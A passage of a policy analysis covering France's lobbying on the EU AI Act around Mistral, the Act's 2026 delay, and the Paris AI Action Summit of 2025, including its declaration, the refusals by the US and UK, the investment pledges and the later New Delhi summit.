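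The French position was so close to Mistral's that critics asked how France had come to adopt it, and many pointed to O. Corporate Europe Observatory describes him as Mistral's main lobbyist. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. As a minister in 2022, he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. He also sat with Mensch on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI.

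The same account says the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, which polices conflicts of interest in France, had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. His Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million, but the group does not explain how he could hold them under this ban. French senators criticised the arrangement. Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, replied that the High Authority was responsible for ensuring that former ministers had no conflicts of interest. PYMNTS, citing Euractiv, reports that he also denied that France had become a spokesman for private interests and said the government had listened to everyone.

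There is strong evidence that Mistral had access to policymakers. Within just over two months of its founding, it had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, joined Mistral at a dinner with Macron at the Élysée. He later wrote that he had said something one week and seen the country's top leaders make an announcement based on it the next.

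It is harder to show that the access changed French policy. The French government wanted a national champion, so it already had a reason to protect Mistral, and it named the company openly in the negotiations. Germany took the same position and had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, which insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should cover only applications. France might well have argued as it did even if O had never worked for Mistral.

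In February 2024, about two weeks before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The timing was bad for a company that had asked for lighter rules in the name of European sovereignty. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the talks. He reported that people involved in the talks had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green MEPs asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would examine the partnership under competition law. The French government denied knowing about the deal in advance.

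The evidence for the accusation is weak, resting on timing and the impressions of people in the talks. Mistral had its own motive to lobby, and €15 million was small compared with its first funding round. However, the American companies could have benefited from the campaign without directing it, because under the joint paper OpenAI would have been as safe from fines as Mistral.

Mensch told Le Monde in early 2024 that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", which suggests that the warnings of the previous autumn were either exaggerated or very effective. A year later, according to Bertuzzi (2025), he still thought the law was premature and too focused on technology, but he called it "in a workable state" and saw fragmented markets as a bigger problem.

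By 2026 he was accusing the Americans of wanting too much regulation. In franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he dismisses the warnings of OpenAI and Anthropic as "marketing of fear" meant to stop competitors from catching up. In September, Mistral also accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). He may be right about their motives, since the fixed costs of regulation weigh less on a large company, but those motives don't determine whether the warnings are true.

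### From weaker rules to later ones

After the law passed, France mostly stopped arguing about its content. MLex reported that the French government wanted a "legislative pause" during the new Commission's term so that the EU could concentrate on implementing existing law. France also urged the Commission to finish the code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The code is loosely based on the one in the joint paper, but it is backed by binding duties.

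On 6 June 2025, Pollet and a co-author reported that the Commission was open to delaying some of its AI rules if guidance or standards for companies were not ready in time, according to the co-author's summary, which Pollet (2025) reposted. Standards turn a law's general demands into technical steps, and without them each company has to guess what will satisfy the regulator. The condition therefore gave the Commission a practical reason for a delay that many governments and companies also wanted for political reasons.

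The story proved accurate. Macron had already promised simpler rules at the Paris summit that February. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reported that the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, joined Germany at the Berlin summit in November in backing a 12-month freeze on the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission published its proposal that same week, on 19 November, so her speech probably came too late to shape it.

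The Parliament approved the resulting law on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026), it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This 16-month delay is four months longer than France and Germany had asked for. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, as ComplexDiscovery notes. But CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) also reports a new ban on certain sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material made with AI.

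The delay does not cover general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026), a notice from Luxembourg's industry federation, told companies that enforcement had begun. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This is close to the reverse of what France asked for in 2023, because model developers already face enforcement while most of the rules on high-risk uses, which the joint paper treated as the proper subject of the law, are still a year away.

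## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

Macron made his promise of simpler rules at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. No story on the summit under Pollet's byline is freely available, and POLITICO's *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) credits its European reporting to Pollet's colleagues Pieter Haeck, Tom Bristow and Océane Herrero.

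### From safety to "action"

The British government began this series of summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries and limited the agenda to the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The worry was that someone would misuse such a model or that humans would lose control of it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

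The summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the "action" in the summit's name meant getting people to adopt AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public-service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Of these, only trust in AI was close to the agenda of earlier summits.

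Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier, but France had changed course long before that. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) reported in July 2024 that Paris had already given frontier risks lower priority in favour of openness and innovation. At that stage, France mainly wanted to talk about public-interest AI, which meant wider access, a smaller environmental footprint and a say for more countries.

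Trump contributed to the summit's later turn towards investment. On 21 January 2025 he announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Within days the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had built a cutting-edge chatbot at a fraction of its competitors' costs. POLITICO's *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* (2025) says the two announcements alarmed the French government, which then used the summit to promote European companies. One European official called the event "a Cannes festival" for start-ups.

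The side events still covered safety research. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, which came out shortly before the summit, and he spent the week discussing it around Paris.

### What the declaration commits its signatories to

The main diplomatic result was a short *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full text. The signatories set six priorities. They want AI to be accessible, trustworthy, good for jobs and environmentally sustainable, and they want innovation without market concentration and closer international cooperation.

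Nine countries, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and agreed to create a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The text sets no budget or deadline for these steps and does not oblige any country to change its laws.

In the paragraph on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promise to keep addressing is to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. They don't mention losing control of advanced models, which had been a main concern at Bletchley.

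Sources give different numbers of signatories. The Canadian copy lists 58 states (counting the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission, which makes 60. CSIS counts 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Another copy, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), adds organisations such as the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face, but lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia.

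The exact number of signatories has no legal importance because the statement is not binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classes it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, and records that all the EU governments had endorsed it by the evening of 6 February. France did secure a broad range of signatories, including China, India and a good number of African and Latin American states. Bletchley's declaration had 29 signatories and Seoul's had 11.

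### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for not signing. heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, citing POLITICO, attributed the refusal to the wording about "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS adds that Washington reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation. The Americans seem to have objected to the text's vocabulary and to governing AI through international bodies. They can hardly have feared its legal effects, since it regulates nothing.

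The British government said almost the opposite, that the statement was too weak. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Another British comment was that the country signs only what is in its national interest.

John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, suspects that Britain wanted to stay close to the United States and also prefers lighter regulation than the EU does. Both explanations are plausible. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fits Britain's stated concern with security, but it also drops a word that the new American administration disliked.

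The French hosts had prepared for some countries not to sign. Before the summit, an aide to Macron told POLITICO that Paris was "very comfortable" with the American reset and that the text would show a collective effort even without every signature. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, spoke of "coalitions of the willing", French Tech Journal reported. This was a sensible way to lower expectations, but it worked less well because the missing countries were the United States, home to most of the leading AI laboratories, and the United Kingdom, which started the summits.

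### The €109 billion, investor by investor

Macron announced €109 billion of investment pledges for AI in France. He said they were "at the right scale" compared with the recent American announcements, according to Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*. His comparison is fair relative to population, since France has about a fifth as many people as the United States and the pledges are a little over a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion.

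The breakdown below comes mostly from Stargardter's list for Reuters, which relies on the Élysée and the companies. The figure for Iliad, a French telecoms group, is from Capacity Media.

| Investor | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | up to €50 billion | AI financing "in the years ahead", including a 1-gigawatt data centre |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | AI projects |
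| Fluidstack | €10 billion | first phase of a supercomputer, planned for 2026 |
| Digital Realty | up to €6 billion | data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Amazon | €6 billion by 2031 | cloud infrastructure, including €1.2 billion pledged in May 2024 |
| Apollo | $5 billion | first tranche for AI-related energy |
| Iliad | €3 billion | AI infrastructure |
| Equinix | €630 million | data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |
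| Mistral | no figure given | a large supercomputer |

These add up to about €100 billion, even with every "up to" amount counted in full, so the rest must come from Mistral or from investors not on the list. The first three rows account for €80 billion. The Emirati share is especially uncertain, because POLITICO had put that agreement at "more than €30 billion" only days earlier. If the Emirates invested only €30 billion, the total would fall below €90 billion. At least part of Amazon's money was not new.

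Most of the investment is also foreign money for buildings, chips and power. It brings construction work and local computing capacity, but the models running in a data centre in France may still be foreign.

### The EU's plan and Current AI

The next day, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a larger total of €200 billion. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion under a private scheme called the AI Champions initiative, and the Commission's new programme, InvestAI, would add €50 billion. As in Macron's announcement, private pledges made up most of the total. Von der Leyen also spoke of investments of €10 billion in 12 "AI factories", which Pascarella describes as public supercomputers that start-ups and scientists could use.

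Governments, companies and philanthropists funded a foundation called Current AI to pursue the public-interest agenda. On the eve of the launch, French Tech Journal described the planned foundation as a neutral body that would gather large datasets for training AI. Current AI started with commitments of $400 million, a substantial budget for a non-profit but less than half a percent of the money Macron announced for data centres.

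### Macron's promise and Vance's speech

Macron said that Europe had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world and simplify its rules, both on AI and on the building permits and other procedures that slow down data centres. Agence Europe's *At Paris AI Summit, France calls on EU to "simplify procedures"* presents simplifying these procedures as a condition for Europe to meet its own commitments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, shared his concern about AI regulation. She told POLITICO at the summit that the AI Act should not create "any extra burden", although she also spoke of balancing investment in AI with regulation.

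CSIS also noted that when Macron described the European model of AI in his speech, he talked about intellectual property, creativity and protecting children rather than fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas on which the Commission had built the AI Act.

Vice-President JD Vance spoke on the second day. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a growing industry, and said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act and General Data Protection Regulation, and said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

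His best argument was that restricting AI now would favour incumbents, and that the companies asking for the strictest rules were the largest ones. Mensch made nearly the same point against OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

He left before von der Leyen spoke, but her speech was also mostly about opportunity. The two sides were closer than his walkout implied. Both wanted more investment and fewer burdens, and they differed mainly on whether Europe may enforce its existing laws against American companies.

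French industry was pleased with the attention but wanted more. *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit* (Rose, 2025) reports that executives crowded the hall for a word with Macron at Station F, the Paris start-up campus that hosted the business day. One of them told him that he also needed "to bring the entire country on board".

### The complaints about safety and business

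Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered extremely vague. Many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had by then published the frameworks they had promised, but according to CSIS, none presented them in Paris. The companies showed new products there instead.

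When a draft leaked before the summit, critics said its language on safety was too weak, while there was still time to change it. Bouverot answered that the tone would be "neither catastrophising, nor naive", as Fortune (2025) reported from an AFP interview, but this didn't address their complaint about the content. France could have kept a paragraph on the risks of frontier models without frightening anyone, and doing so might have removed one of Britain's stated reasons for refusing to sign.

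A better defence is that a summit of 100 countries cannot spend two days on models that only a handful of them can build. Kenya and Chile have more immediate use for datasets and computing power. But losing a regular meeting on frontier risk was a real drawback, and nobody in Paris proposed another place to discuss the subject. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who sat on the steering committee, found it "stunning" that the discussion of safe AI had been left to the Chinese. Her organisation is nonetheless listed as a signatory of the declaration.

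Other campaigners thought business had taken over. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, wrote of billion-dollar promises and Big Tech parties. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they did credit the organisers with putting AI's environmental impact on the international agenda. David Cormand, a French Green MEP, was harsher in Kulturaustausch, calling it "a flashy summit" with no real ethical or regulatory vision.

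The organisers had been open about the summit's commercial purpose. Macron's office had promised "massive" investments beforehand, and the digital minister, Clara Chappaz, said the public events were meant to "stoke confidence and speed up adoption". But more than 800 people, from NGOs and research as well as business, had worked in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024. Their involvement probably explains why the declaration reads so differently from the speeches.

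### What became of the pledges

Sixteen months later, some of the investors had sites and larger budgets. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* reports that at the government's annual investment conference on 1 June 2026, Brookfield raised its plan from €20 billion to €30 billion and named two sites in northern France, near Cambrai and at Escaudain. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and Bpifrance were about to choose a second site, worth about €7.5 billion. The biggest new investor was the Japanese group SoftBank, which pledged an initial €45 billion for data centres in the north by 2031.

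The government put the conference's total across all industries at €93 billion. Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, found that only SoftBank's €45 billion was a firm contractual commitment, and that the rest was a mix of conditional ceilings and multi-year plans. Brookfield's increase was therefore not a firm commitment. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gives a higher figure for AI alone, probably because it includes the full €75 billion that SoftBank may eventually spend. Another conference in November, for French investors, produced nearly €15 billion, according to Euronews' *Près de 15 milliards d'euros d'investissements nouveaux annoncés* (2026), and data centres again featured prominently.

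Electricity may decide how much of this gets built. In Paris, Macron had advertised France's nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Chang reports that the June pledges would add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, and that officials and investors expect grid limits and slow permits to cause delays. Running 10 gigawatts around the clock for a year would take:

10 GW × 8,760 hours = 87.6 terawatt-hours

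That is close to France's entire net electricity exports in 2024, which were a record, so the pledges could use up nearly all of the country's surplus.

French politicians have started to argue over who should get the electricity. Marzolf and Herrero (2026) report in *France's edge in AI race is cheap energy* that presidential candidates from the Greens to the National Rally want some form of preferential access for European companies. Mensch made a similar case to G7 leaders in June, telling POLITICO that "electricity is the primary substrate". This is in some tension with Macron's approach at the summit, where he used the same electricity to attract foreign investors.

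The promise of sustainable AI has fared worse. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) covers about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 European countries. If most of the roughly 800 planned ones go ahead, they could add almost 120 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as Belgium emits. Companies will probably cancel some of them, and a French site on nuclear power emits far less than one that runs on gas. However, when France uses electricity for its data centres instead of exporting it, its neighbours must generate that electricity some other way.

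Macron's promise on rules had the clearest result, the EU's delay of much of the AI Act. The summit was only partly responsible, because other governments also pushed for a delay. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reported that Poland, which then held the Council presidency, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism at a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025, the day Pollet's joint story appeared.

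### The next summit, in New Delhi

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for no more of these summits because this one had produced so little. India held the next one in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit.

The change of name from "action" to "impact" was smaller than the one from "safety" to "action". In an interview there, Virkkunen said that AI governance must move beyond safety debates and focus on access, interoperability and real-world effects, especially in emerging economies (Mukul, *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*). This is close to what France had wanted in 2024, before Stargate. Researchers who met in Paris on 9 February to prepare for New Delhi also returned to the energy question, discussing how to expand AI with limited power. HEC Paris' *India Summit Asks If AI Can Scale Without Breaking Trust*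 (2026) reports that they wanted better proof of reliability rather than simply "more AI".

Bombourg (2026), in *Week 8*, contrasts Macron's business pitch in Paris in 2025 with his dramatically different tone in New Delhi and calls the speeches "two strategies". The setting may explain some of the difference, as Macron was promoting French sites to investors in Paris and had less reason to do so at India's summit.
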